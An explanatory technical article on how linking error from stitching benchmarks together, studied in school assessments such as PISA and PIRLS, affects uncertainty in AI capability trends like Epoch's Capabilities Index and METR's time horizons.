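# Linking error and uncertainty in long-run AI capability trends

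## Why a long-run trend has to be joined together, and what errors that adds

A long-run trend in AI capability compares models released years apart. Researchers measure models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, but few benchmarks stay informative for long. Drawing a curve from 2023 to late 2026 therefore requires putting results from different benchmarks on a common scale. Specialists in educational testing call this linking. Linking adds uncertainty to comparisons over time, because the trend would have come out somewhat different if other items (test questions), benchmarks or models had been used to join the tests. This uncertainty is called linking error. International school assessments face the same problem, and PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, publishes an estimate of its linking error.

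### No single test spans the period

A benchmark can rank models only when their scores fall between its floor and its ceiling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the problem at each end. The first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was considerably more capable. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would probably both score near the maximum on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning. Most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning that scores bunch up near the maximum.

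Current models all score near 100% on a test that separated the models of 2023, and the 2023 models would have scored zero on a test hard enough for current ones, so neither test can be used to estimate the slope of the trend over the whole period.

A school example shows how the joining works. A teacher gives one class a 40-question paper in June and gives a new class a different 40-question paper the next June. Ten questions, called the common items, appear in both papers. The first class averages 70% and the second 60%, but both average 65% on the common items. This probably means that the classes are about equally good and the second paper was harder by roughly ten points, which the teacher can correct for.

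Suppose one of those ten shared questions was about fractions, and the second class happened to do a fractions project in May. Everyone in that class gets the question right, compared with half of the first class. That alone raises the second class's average on the shared questions by five percentage points, and the teacher will mistake this for a general improvement. A different set of ten shared questions would have given a different correction, and the error that comes from which questions happen to be shared is called linking error.

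AI benchmarks are usually linked through shared models rather than shared questions, because two benchmarks rarely have questions in common but researchers can run the same model on both. If a model gets 80% on one benchmark and 30% on the other, the difference gives some idea of how much harder the second is. Models with scores on both are called bridging models. They serve the same purpose as the teacher's ten shared questions, and an unusual bridging model, such as one trained heavily on code, can distort the link in the same way as the fractions question.

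### The curve that turns scores into ability

Taking ten points off everyone is crude. A harder paper costs an average pupil a lot and the best pupil almost nothing. Large assessments handle this with item response theory (IRT), a family of models that predict success on a task from the test-taker's ability and the task's difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* page gives the version that this research institute uses for AI models:

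expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how fast the expected score rises as C passes D. When C equals D, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The curve flattens towards 100% when C is far above D and towards 0% when C is far below D.

A benchmark's slope affects how many benchmarks a long trend needs. Epoch compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on its scale: WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At 150, the expected scores are 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. The steeper benchmark separates models of similar capability well, but only over a short range, so a long trend built from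 steep benchmarks needs more of them and more joints between them.

The flat ends of the curve also explain why a nearly saturated benchmark makes a poor bridge. At an expected score p, the curve's slope is α × p × (1 − p). The slope is 0.25α at a score of 50% and 0.0475α at 95%, about a fifth as much, so the same error in the score produces roughly five times as much uncertainty about capability. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a toy calculation with the same result: a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath determines a model's capability to about 0.75 points on Epoch's scale, while a score of 95% determines it only to about 4. The post warns against relying on the specific curves, but the general point follows from the formula. A model that scores 97% on the old benchmark and 2% on the new one technically counts as a bridging model but provides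 very little information about the distance between them.

Different sets of common items produce different links, even when a huge number of pupils take the test. Any set would produce the same link if the IRT curve described every question perfectly, but Monseur and Berezner (2007), in *The Computation of Equating Errors in International Surveys in Education*, point out that this never quite happens. Small edits to a question, its place in the booklet or a change in the curriculum can make the question easier or harder relative to the others.

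### What goes into the error of a trend

Sampling error is the uncertainty from observing only some of the people, models or attempts of interest. For example, an assessment may test a few thousand pupils to estimate how a whole country performs. Measurement noise is chance variation in an individual result, as when a pupil has a bad morning or a model solves a task on one run and fails it on the next. Both affect the results at each end of a trend, even when no linking is involved.

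Linking error arises only in comparisons across editions of a test. Martin, Mullis and colleagues (2012), in *Estimating linking error in PIRLS*, trace it to changes in the pool of items, as the organisers publish old questions and write new ones, and to changes in the statistical properties of the items that the editions share. It does not affect comparisons between two countries that took the same edition, or between two AI models that researchers ran on the same benchmark in the same way.

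There are also systematic shifts, which push everything in one direction. If all ten of the teacher's shared questions leaked, she could not fix the problem by choosing among them. In AI, such shifts can occur when developers optimise for well-known benchmarks or when an evaluator changes how it runs or scores the tests.

Statisticians express the random parts as standard errors. A standard error is the typical distance by which an estimate would miss if someone repeated the whole exercise many times. For a change between two dates the basic sum is

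SE(trend) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² + LE²)

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors at the two ends, each with its sampling error and measurement noise inside, and LE is the linking error. The terms go in as squares because the variances of independent errors add up, while the errors themselves partly cancel. Systematic shifts have no term in the sum.

Suppose each end of the trend has a standard error of 3 points and the linking error is 4 points. The standard error of the trend is then √(9 + 9 + 16), or 5.8 points. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of pupils, so testing four times as many at both ends would halve each end's standard error to 1.5 (if measurement noise averages out too) and reduce the total to 4.5. With a hundred times as many pupils, the total would be 4.02. It can't fall below 4, because testing more pupils only shows more exactly how this particular set of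 shared questions behaved. In the school example, a second class of 3,000 that had all done the fractions project would have misled the teacher just as much as a class of 30. Using more shared questions, or questions that drift less, reduces the linking error.

In big assessments, where the samples are already large, this third term can be much larger than the others. Monseur and Berezner cite two American studies. Michaelides and Haertel attributed 82.6% of the total error variance to the sampling of common items. Sheehan and Mislevy, using data from the US national assessment, put the linking share at about 90% on average. In their study, the reading scores of nine-year-olds had fallen by about three standard errors when the calculation left out linking error, but by only one when it was included, which is weak evidence of a real decline.

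Martin and colleagues, by contrast, found only a small linking error between the 2001 and 2006 editions of PIRLS, an international reading test for primary-school pupils, and it hardly changed which differences were significant. They attribute this to the two editions sharing almost half of their items. They also calculated the error differently, so their result is not fully comparable with the American figures. Still, the size of the error clearly depends on the design of the test, so it has to be estimated for each new series.

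The same is true for AI, with attempts in place of pupils. Running a model on each task sixty times instead of six reduces the noise in its score on those tasks, but not the error that comes from the choice of tasks or from the choice of benchmarks and bridging models used to link the series.

### How to put a number on it

The formula needs a value for LE, and for a complicated series there is often no simple equation for it. The usual solution is the bootstrap, which draws new datasets with replacement from the observed one, repeats the analysis on each, and measures how much the results vary. The teacher would draw ten questions from her ten shared ones, so that some may appear several times and others not at all, then recompute the correction, and do this a thousand times. The standard deviation of the thousand corrections estimates her linking error. If she resampled the pupils instead,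 she would get the sampling error, so the meaning of a bootstrap error depends on what was resampled. When items come in clusters, such as several questions about one text, the resampling has to keep track of the clusters, because a text that has become familiar can change the difficulty of all its questions at once. A hierarchical bootstrap does this by resampling at nested levels, for example first the texts and then the questions within them. Monseur and Berezner use a related method, the jackknife, which leaves out one item or one cluster at a time. A test with 30 independent items yields 30 estimates, each from 29 items. Both methods treat the items as a sample from a larger pool of items that could have served as well, and neither can detect an error that all the items share.

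A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repetitions of the study. When the errors are roughly bell-shaped, it extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate. Suppose the invented trend above was a gain of 10 points. Without the linking term, the standard error is 4.2 and the interval runs from 1.7 to 18.3, so the gain looks real. With the term, the interval runs from −1.4 to 21.4, which includes zero, so the data are also consistent with no change. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best AI models gained 0.55 units a year on their original scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Readers need to know which errors such an interval includes. Fitting a straight line through capability estimates as if they were exact produces an interval that leaves out linking error and is therefore too narrow.

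A credible interval comes from a Bayesian analysis, in which the researcher starts with a prior, a judgment of how plausible each value is before seeing the data, and uses the data to update it into a new probability distribution. A 90% credible interval contains 90% of that distribution, and Epoch's runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. If the model and the prior are right, the value lies in that range with 90% probability, which is how many people wrongly interpret a confidence interval. A 90% interval is also narrower than a 95% interval from the same distribution, so comparing a 90% credible interval with a 95% confidence interval by eye can mislead. Epoch switched its capability index to a Bayesian method, which Barry (2026) describes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

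### Two series, and the claims that rest on them

That index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a capability scale fitted jointly to many models' scores on many benchmarks (41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*). Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places everything else relative to them. In a table from September 2026, Epoch AI put GPT-4, from March 2023, at 126.2, with a 90% interval of 120.8 to 130.1. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by November the record was 174, held by Claude Fable 5.2.

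The other series comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, at which a model is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. Human working time replaces the difficulty D in the IRT curve, which puts very short and very long tasks on a common scale without any bridging models. The tasks themselves still have to change as models improve. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite then in use. The November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so the series has another joint. An earlier change of suite had already moved the estimates,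 and METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models at that time, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

People draw strong conclusions from series like these. Epoch's September figures show the frontier advancing 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before they answer) appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training. Newsroom America reports that METR's time horizon doubles every four months. In November 2026, METR estimated that progress at the AI developer Anthropic, on the company's own benchmark index, had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted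 most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little of that estimate.

All of these are claims about slopes. Some are claims about a change in slope, which are harder to establish because both slopes are uncertain. How large is the linking error for the ECI and for METR's time horizons, and do the claims about the pace of progress still hold when it is added to the other errors?

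## How school assessments estimate and publish linking error

PISA has included a linking error in its trends since the 2003 round, and statisticians have argued ever since about how to calculate it. Several of the problems they ran into also affect AI benchmarks. For example, questions about the same text tend to change in difficulty together, and a link that works well for one country can work poorly for another.

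PISA usually runs every three years and reports reading, mathematics and science on scales that originally had an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100 across OECD countries. Each round concentrates on one subject, the major domain, and tests the other two with fewer items. Reading was the major domain in 2000 and a minor one in 2003, so the reading link between those two rounds used a small part of the original test.

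### PISA's original formula

For 2003, PISA reused 28 of the 138 reading items from 2000. Monseur and Berezner print the difficulty of each reused item in both rounds, so a reader can follow the whole calculation.

The calculation starts by estimating every item's difficulty separately in each round. PISA used the Rasch model, the IRT curve with the same slope for all items. Difficulty is measured in logits, and a pupil whose ability is one logit above an item's difficulty has a 73% chance of getting it right.

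To give the two sets of difficulties a common zero, PISA then subtracted the average of the 28 items from each set. The Rasch model cannot distinguish a test that has become easier for everyone from a group of pupils who have all improved, and this step attributes any such overall change to the pupils. The resulting values show how hard each item is compared with the other 27.

Subtracting one set of difficulties from the other gives each item's shift. One item had a relative difficulty of −1.70 logits in 2000 and −2.08 in 2003, so it became nearly 0.4 logits easier relative to the other items. Another went from −0.89 to −0.56, so it became a third of a logit harder. If every shift were zero, any selection from the 28 items would produce the same link.

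The linking error is the standard deviation of the shifts divided by the square root of the number of items:

LE = s / √n = 0.218 / √28 = 0.041 logits

On the PISA reading scale this is 3.75 points. The formula is the usual one for the standard error of an average, applied to items instead of people, so it does not include the number of pupils. Halving the error requires four times as many common items, or items whose difficulties shift half as much.

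Martin and colleagues list the linking errors from the early PISA rounds. The reading and science links used 22 to 28 items and had errors between 3.11 and 5.30 points, while the mathematics link from 2003 to 2006 used 48 items and had an error of 1.38 points. The extra items alone would have reduced the error by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.5, so the mathematics items probably also drifted less.

### Questions about the same passage

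The formula is correct only if the items shift independently. PISA's reading items come in units, groups of questions about one text, and the 28 common items belonged to eight units. In one unit, all three questions became easier, by 0.39, 0.29 and 0.39 logits. In another, all four became harder. Three questions that shift together are closer to one independent observation than to three.

Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several people from each household, and Monseur and Berezner adapted a formula from that field:

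LE = √(σ_B² / n_B + σ_W² / n)

Here σ_B² is the variance of the shifts between units, σ_W² is the variance within units, n_B is the number of units and n is the total number of items. In the reading data, σ_B² is 0.0232 and σ_W² is 0.0264. With 8 units and 28 items, the linking error is 0.062 logits, or a little over 5.6 PISA points. This is about 50% larger than the official figure of 3.75 points.

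About three quarters of the variance comes from the term for units. Writing more questions about the same eight texts would reduce only the other quarter. Even an unlimited number of questions would leave an error of 0.054 logits, so PISA would need more texts to get below that.

The OECD accepted this criticism. The OECD's *PISA 2012 Technical Report* (2014) credits Monseur and Berezner with showing that the old calculation was inadequate, and gives the formula that PISA used from 2006:

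LE = √[Σ m_j² (c_j − c)² / (K(K − 1) m²)]

K is the number of units, m_j is the number of score points in unit j, m is the average number of points per unit, c_j is the average shift in unit j, and c is the average of c_j across units. The formula uses only the shifts of whole units. It gives more weight to units worth more points, because some questions allow partial credit and have more influence on a pupil's score. Applying it to the 28 reading items from 2003, with one point for each, gives 0.060 logits, almost the same as Monseur and Berezner's result.

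A less technical disagreement concerns what the items represent. Monseur and Berezner treat even a complete set of items as a sample from the many that could have served, because a reading test is supposed to show how well pupils read in general. They reject the view that only the 138 reading items from 2000 matter. On that view, the error for 2003, when 28 of those items were reused, should be about 10% smaller, and the error for the link from 2003 to 2006 would be zero, since PISA 2006 reused every reading item from 2003. But results from an unchanged test can still be misleading if schools start teaching something that happens to help with those particular texts. The same argument applies to an unchanged AI benchmark when it is used to draw conclusions about anything broader than the benchmark itself.

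### Leaving out one passage at a time

A formula needs a new derivation whenever the scaling becomes more complicated. Monseur and Berezner therefore proposed the jackknife, leaving out one unit at a time. With G units, the linking error is

LE = √[((G − 1) / G) × Σ (trend without unit i − trend with all units)²]

The factor in front is needed because each new estimate still uses nearly all the items, so the estimates differ far less than results from independent tests would.

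They first tried the method on simulated data, where the right answer is available. They gave 10,000 simulated pupils identical abilities at two dates, so that any trend in the results had to be an error. The test had 50 items in 10 units. At the second date they added random shifts with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits to the difficulties, and varied how much of the variance came from the unit as a whole. For each setting they generated 100 sets of shifts. The results, in points on a scale with a standard deviation of 100, were:

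| Share of the variance that comes from the unit | Formula for clusters | Actual spread of the 100 trends | Average jackknife estimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 10.00 | 8.98 | 9.44 |
| 50% | 12.25 | 11.85 | 11.63 |
| 75% | 14.14 | 13.50 | 13.79 |

The jackknife estimate was close to the actual spread in every case. The original PISA formula would have given 7.1 in all three rows, which is about half the true error in the last row.

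Using real pupils' results, Monseur and Berezner removed each of the eight reading units in turn and recalculated every country's average for 2003. Removing one unit lowered the Greek average by almost 16 points, because Greek pupils had found its questions much easier than pupils elsewhere did. The linking errors ranged from 6.4 points for Iceland to 19.9 for Mexico, while PISA was using 3.75 for every country.

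Japan's reading score dropped from 522 to 498, and PISA reported the drop as highly significant. Monseur and Berezner put Japan's linking error at 13.85 points. The 24-point drop is 1.73 times that error, which is below the usual significance threshold of 1.96 even before adding sampling error.

These national figures are rough, because a standard deviation calculated from eight passages can easily be off by a quarter. The same calculation for the OECD average, using the shifts that Monseur and Berezner list, gives about 6.9 points, much nearer to the cluster formula's result. Much of the error in countries such as Mexico therefore seems to come from passages that suited that country's pupils unusually well or badly.

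PISA applies one correction to all countries, so the OECD treats the linking error as an amount added equally to every pupil's score. Such an error cancels out of the gap between boys and girls, and out of any change in that gap over time. The OECD applies the same reasoning to the gap between two countries. But if the choice of texts affects Greece by 16 points and Finland by one, part of the error remains in a comparison of their trends.

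### What changed in 2015

PISA replaced both its scaling model and its method of estimating linking error in 2015, the round in which most countries moved from paper to computers. The OECD's *PISA 2015 Technical Report* (2017) explains that the old model assumed the same slope for every item, and that this assumption did not hold for a fair number of them. The analysts pooled the records of about two million pupils from the rounds between 2000 and 2012. In reading, they found a poor fit in 1,233 of 18,603 combinations of item, country and round. They reduced this number to 250 by letting slopes vary where necessary and giving some items their own parameters in particular countries. However, an item with separate parameters in one country no longer links that country's results to those of other countries.

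For 2015, PISA also estimated one set of item parameters from all the data since 2006, a procedure called concurrent calibration. Most of the common items now have a single difficulty across rounds, so there are no longer two separate estimates to subtract. The old formula also covered only difficulties, not slopes, and captured only one source of uncertainty, the drift of the common items. The OECD wanted to include the effects of changes to the model, the calibration samples and the other items in the test.

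The replacement method compares countries instead of items. Analysts score pupils' answers from an earlier round twice, once with the item parameters from that round and once with the new ones. The pupils and their answers are the same, so any difference in a country's average comes from the scaling. The linking error is the spread of these differences across countries. If four countries' averages change by −4, −1, +1 and +4 points, the standard deviation is 2.9 points, and this is the linking error for all four.

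PISA uses a measure of spread called Sn, which a few unusual countries can't inflate. For each country, PISA calculates the median distance between that country's difference and every other country's. It then takes the median of those medians and multiplies it by 1.1926, so that the result matches the standard deviation when the data are bell-shaped.

The analysts align the old and new scales before comparing them, so the differences average out to about zero across countries. The original formula was meant to measure shifts that affect every country equally, but this alignment removes them. The new number instead describes how much countries move relative to each other, yet PISA still treats it as a common shift that cancels out in comparisons between groups.

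Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2024), in *An examination of the linking error currently used in PISA*, compared the statistical behaviour of the two methods and concluded that the new linking error is not a generalisation of the old one. The new error reflects different aspects of uncertainty, including errors in the model. A fall in the published linking error between 2012 and 2015 therefore doesn't prove that the link improved.

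### The published errors and what they do to a trend

The OECD's *PISA 2018 Results (Volume I)* (2019) gives the following linking errors for comparisons with 2018, in PISA points. They all come from the newer method.

| Compared with 2018 | Reading | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2000 | 4.04 | – | – |
| 2003 | 7.77 | 2.80 | – |
| 2006 | 5.24 | 3.18 | 3.47 |
| 2009 | 3.52 | 3.54 | 3.59 |
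| 2012 | 3.74 | 3.34 | 4.01 |
| 2015 | 3.93 | 2.33 | 1.51 |

The dashes mark comparisons that PISA does not allow, because the subject had not yet been a major domain.

Suppose a country's average reading score rises by 8 points from 2015 to 2018, with a standard error of 2.5 points in each round. Without linking error, the standard error of the change is √(2.5² + 2.5²), or 3.54 points. Dividing the gain by this gives z = 2.26, which is above the 1.96 needed for statistical significance. Including the linking error of 3.93 points raises the standard error to √(2.5² + 2.5² + 3.93²), or 5.29 points, and lowers z to 1.51, so the gain is no longer statistically significant.

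The same gain in science would still be significant, because the linking error there is only 1.51, which gives z = 2.08. In reading, even a country that tested all its pupils and measured each one perfectly would need a 7.7-point change, which is large by PISA's standards, to reach significance.

The errors in the reading column do not grow steadily with the distance between rounds. The comparison with 2009 has a smaller error than the one with 2015, and the comparison with 2000 has about half the error of the one with 2003. Errors do not accumulate from one round to the next because each entry compares a round's original scaling directly with the scaling from 2018. The size of each error depends on how well the round measured the subject and how much its scaling has changed since.

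This would explain the large figure for 2003, when reading had 28 items, compared with 138 in 2000. Science in 2015 was a major domain with 184 items, and that round already used computers and the new model, so rescaling its data in 2018 had little effect. Reading in 2015 was a minor domain, and PISA then redefined what the reading test should cover for 2018. These are only likely explanations, since the OECD does not break the errors down by cause. Each figure is also an estimate from a limited number of countries, so the gap between 3.52 and 3.93 is not strong evidence of a real difference.

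### Trends across more than two rounds

The error in a chain of links depends partly on whether the same items appear throughout. For an item that PISA used in 2003, 2006 and 2009, the shift from 2003 to 2006 plus the shift from 2006 to 2009 equals the shift from 2003 to 2009. If the item was unusually easy in 2006 alone, this raises the first shift and lowers the second by the same amount, so the total doesn't change.

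If each link uses different items, the link errors don't cancel and their variances add up. Two independent links with an error of 4 points each give a total error of 5.7 points, and five give 8.9. An AI trend that moves from one benchmark to the next as each saturates is closer to this situation than to PISA's.

Because links can share items, the OECD calculates the covariance between linking errors, which measures how much they tend to move together. It needs this for any trend over three or more rounds. To estimate the linking error in the average change per three years, the OECD simulates 2,000 sets of linking errors with the right sizes and covariances, assuming that no country's performance has changed. It then fits a trend line to each set and uses the spread of the slopes as the linking error.

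School assessments estimate the linking error in the percentage of pupils below a certain level by adding 500 random linking errors to the pupils' scores and recounting each time. The result depends on how many pupils score near the cut-off. A shift of 4 points moves many pupils across a cut-off in the middle of the distribution, but very few across one at the edge.

To find out whether a country improved faster in one period than in the previous one, one subtracts the earlier gain from the later gain:

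(2009 − 2006) − (2006 − 2003) = 2009 − 2 × 2006 + 2003

The difference between the two gains includes the middle round's result twice, so that round's sampling variance is multiplied by four. If the result for the middle round, 2006, happens to be too high, the first gain looks too large and the second too small.

The OECD calculates the standard error of a change in trend for Greek mathematics results, which rose from 445 in 2003 to 459 in 2006 and 466 in 2009. The gain shrank from 14 points to 7. The three averages have standard errors of 3.9, 3.0 and 3.9, and the linking errors are 1.35 and 1.33. Together these give the slowdown a standard error of 8.31 points, which is larger than the 7-point slowdown itself. The two gains would have had to differ by more than 16 points to show that Greece's pace had changed. Without linking error, the standard error would still be 8.15, because the mathematics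 links were good and the Greek samples fairly noisy. Linking error would contribute much more if it were as large as in reading. Claims that AI progress has sped up also depend on the difference between two gains.

### TIMSS, PIRLS and the American national assessment

The International Association for the Evaluation of Educational Achievement (IEA) runs PIRLS and also TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science. According to Monseur and Berezner (2007), the IEA calculated the standard error of a trend from the sampling and measurement errors of the two assessments being compared, and did not include linking error.

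They suspected that this had already produced a false alarm. In 1999, TIMSS reported that mathematics scores in Cyprus had risen significantly since 1995, by 9 points. Four years later it reported a significant fall of 17 points. Of about 20 countries with results for all three years, only Cyprus had a significant rise followed by a significant fall. The reversal may have been real, or it may have come from problems in data collection or from the choice of common items. A standard error without a linking term doesn't account for the uncertainty from the choice of items.

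The IEA protects against linking error mainly by reusing many items. Martin and colleagues explain that TIMSS and PIRLS now aim to carry 60% of their items over to the next edition. The eighth-grade mathematics tests of 2007 and 2011 had 126 items in common, several times the number in PISA's early reading links.

Martin and colleagues also estimated linking errors between the 2001 and 2006 editions of PIRLS, one for each of 26 countries and two Canadian provinces. PIRLS already used concurrent calibration, so their method resembles the one PISA later adopted. They scored pupils' 2001 answers twice, first with the original item parameters and then with parameters estimated from both editions together. For each country or province, they calculated the average difference between a pupil's two scores and used the standard error of that average as the linking error.

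The small errors mentioned in the previous section may be partly due to the method. If rescaling lowered every pupil's score in a country by exactly 3 points, the average difference would be 3, but its standard error would be zero because the difference wouldn't vary between pupils. The method also never leaves out a passage, so it can't show how the trend would have looked with other passages. PIRLS 2001 and 2006 shared four complete passages with 49 questions in total, which an analysis in the style of Monseur and Berezner would treat as four clusters. The small errors do show that the re-estimated parameters had similar effects on different pupils, but the choice of the four passages could still matter a good deal.

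PIRLS took its method of matching old and new scales from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the American national assessment. The method aligns the mean and standard deviation of the same pupils' scores under both calibrations. In a 1988 study quoted by Monseur and Berezner, Sheehan and Mislevy described ignoring the uncertainty of such links as standard practice. Using NAEP data, they found that including it raised the standard error for groups by about 200%, but raised the standard error of an individual pupil's change by only about 2%, because a single pupil's result is already so noisy. The study does not show how NAEP calculates its published errors today.

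### When slopes drift too

Once items can have different slopes, those slopes may also change between rounds. A question may separate strong readers from weak ones less well after schools have drilled everyone in that type of question. Robitzsch (2023), in *Linking Error in the 2PL Model*, derived a linking error for this case. The 2PL model is the IRT curve in which each item has its own difficulty and slope. When one links the scales through the averages of the item parameters, the error in a group's mean is

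LE = √[(τ_b² + (μ − b)² τ_a² − 2(μ − b) τ_ab) / I]

I is the number of common items, μ is the mean ability of the new group and b is the average difficulty of the common items. τ_b is the standard deviation of the shifts in difficulty, τ_a is the standard deviation of the shifts in the logarithm of the slopes, and τ_ab is the covariance between the two kinds of shift. If slopes do not drift, the terms containing τ_a and τ_ab are zero and the formula reduces to PISA's original, τ_b / √I.

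The linking error also depends strongly on the distance between μ and b. With values that Robitzsch used in his simulations (20 common items, 0.25 for both τ_a and τ_b, and a correlation of 0.3 between the shifts), the linking error is 0.056 standard deviations of ability when the items' average difficulty matches the group's average ability. In that case, the drift in the slopes has no effect. The error rises to 0.090 if the items are one standard deviation too hard, and to 0.066 if they are one standard deviation too easy.

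A group whose ability matches an item's difficulty gets half of the answers correct whatever the slope is. Further from that point, a wrong slope leads to a wrong estimate of ability. This is a second reason, besides the flat ends of the curve, that a benchmark much too hard or too easy for the models connecting it to others makes a poor link.

Robitzsch tested his formulas in 48 simulated conditions with 10 to 80 items and different amounts and distributions of drift, repeating each condition 40,000 times. He left out the sampling of pupils so that item choice was the only source of error, and checked how often a 95% interval contained the true value. The version of the formula above, which uses expected values, did about as well as the jackknife. A version that relied more directly on the observed items produced intervals that were too narrow with 10 items but improved as the test got longer.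 A small-sample correction helped somewhat, but this version still did worse than the expected-value version. It also performed poorly for the group's standard deviation when slopes hardly drifted.

The simulated items drifted independently, so the results do not show how well the formulas work for items that share a text. Robitzsch discusses that case separately and warns that leaving out the drift of whole groups of items makes the estimated linking error too small. He also extends the calculation to chains of links, trends and concurrent calibration.

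An average gives every common item the same influence, so a few items with very large shifts can distort it. He therefore also suggests linking through the median or another robust estimator that limits the influence of outliers. In the school example, the fractions question would barely move the median shift of the ten questions. But robust linking assumes that the outliers are flaws. If the new class really has improved at something that only a few questions cover, it ignores part of the improvement.

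### Combining the errors without counting twice

Readers of a trend usually want one figure for its uncertainty. The obvious way to calculate this total error is to add the squares of the sampling and linking errors and take the square root, as in the worked example above.

Robitzsch has examined this combination in several papers, including *Estimation of standard error, linking error and total error* (2024), which covers both ordinary and robust linking. Combining the two errors is difficult partly because they overlap. Analysts never observe an item's true shift, only the difference between two estimates, each of which contains sampling noise because it comes from a limited number of pupils. This noise makes items appear to drift even if their real difficulties have not changed.

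In a later paper, *Linking error estimation in fixed item parameter calibration* (2025), Robitzsch points out that the usual jackknife over items gives too large an estimate for this reason. He proposes a corrected linking error and total error, evaluates them in a simulation, and applies them to PISA's 2006 reading data. The paper covers a design in which analysts hold the item parameters fixed at earlier values and estimate only the new group's distribution.

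The difficulty shifts of the 28 reading items from 2003 had a variance of 0.0475. If each difficulty estimate had a standard error of 0.05 logits in each round, sampling noise would account for 0.005 of that variance, and removing it would lower the linking error from 0.041 to 0.039. If the standard errors were 0.10, noise would account for 0.02, and the corrected linking error would be 0.031. Adding the uncorrected linking error to the sampling error would then count a good part of the same noise twice. The correction is small in PISA because thousands of pupils answer each question. An AI index links its benchmarks through far fewer models, so the double counting could be much larger.

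## How a stitched AI index puts models on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and most of the cells are empty. Ho and colleagues fitted the original version to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, after dropping every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They had 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, or about seven per model.

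Epoch ran some of the benchmarks itself, with the same set-up for every model. It took the other scores from outside leaderboards and developers' own reports, where the set-up often varies from model to model. If a model had several scores on one benchmark under different settings, Ho and colleagues kept the highest.

The empty cells do little harm as long as different models have scores on some of the same benchmarks. In Epoch AI's score table, GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, gets 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of an American school mathematics contest, and 19% on FrontierMath. Having both scores makes it a bridging model between the two benchmarks.

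### Linking two benchmarks by hand

The IRT curve becomes a straight line if one replaces each score with its log-odds, ln(score / (1 − score)), measured in logits:

log-odds of the score = α(C − D)

Suppose benchmarks A and B both have a slope of 1. A model's log-odds are then C − D_A on A and C − D_B on B. Subtracting the second from the first leaves D_B − D_A, the gap in difficulty. The model's capability, C, cancels, so any model with both scores, weak or strong, gives an estimate of the gap. GPT-5 mini's log-odds are 1.27 and −1.45, which would make FrontierMath 2.7 logits harder.

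One model is thin evidence, because it may happen to suit one of the benchmarks. Here are three invented ones:

| Bridging model | Score on A | Score on B | Difference in logits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 80% | 35% | 2.0 |
| Second | 90% | 40% | 2.6 |
| Third | 70% | 30% | 1.7 |

The average difference is 2.1 logits. The three differences have a standard deviation of 0.46, and dividing by √3 gives a standard error of 0.26. This is PISA's original linking formula with models in place of questions. Three models give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96, from about 1.0 to 3.2.

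A long trend needs several such links. If four of them form a chain, each with its own three bridging models, their variances add up and the total error is 0.2646 × √4, or 0.53 logits. Dividing by the slope converts this to ECI points. At a slope of 0.15, about halfway between those of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, the error is 3.5 points, or three months of progress at Epoch's rate of 14 points a year.

PISA's linking error comes from items whose difficulty shifts. In the ECI, the benchmarks are fixed, and the error comes from models that are better at one benchmark than at the other. Adding more bridging models would reduce this error, but adding questions to benchmark A wouldn't.

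Those models also have to be independent of each other, but models from the same developer can share errors, much as PISA questions about the same text do. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests recognition of places in pictures, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. In May 2026, an analysis listed on Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry* page reported that Claude models had outperformed on software engineering in most generations. Three Claude models linking a coding benchmark to a mathematics benchmark would therefore tend to err in the same direction, and the 0.26 from the formula would be too small.

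### What happens when the slopes differ

The hand calculation assumed equal slopes, but real slopes differ widely. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that the differences come from how much a benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. If the questions are all about equally hard, models go from failing most to passing most within a short range of capability, so the slope is steep. A mixture of easy and hard questions makes it shallow.

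If the slopes are unequal, capability no longer cancels, so the difference between a model's two log-odds depends on how strong the model is. The invented scores follow this pattern, with the smallest difference for the weakest model (1.7) and the largest for the strongest (2.6). This was treated as noise in the hand calculation, but it could equally mean that A is steeper than B.

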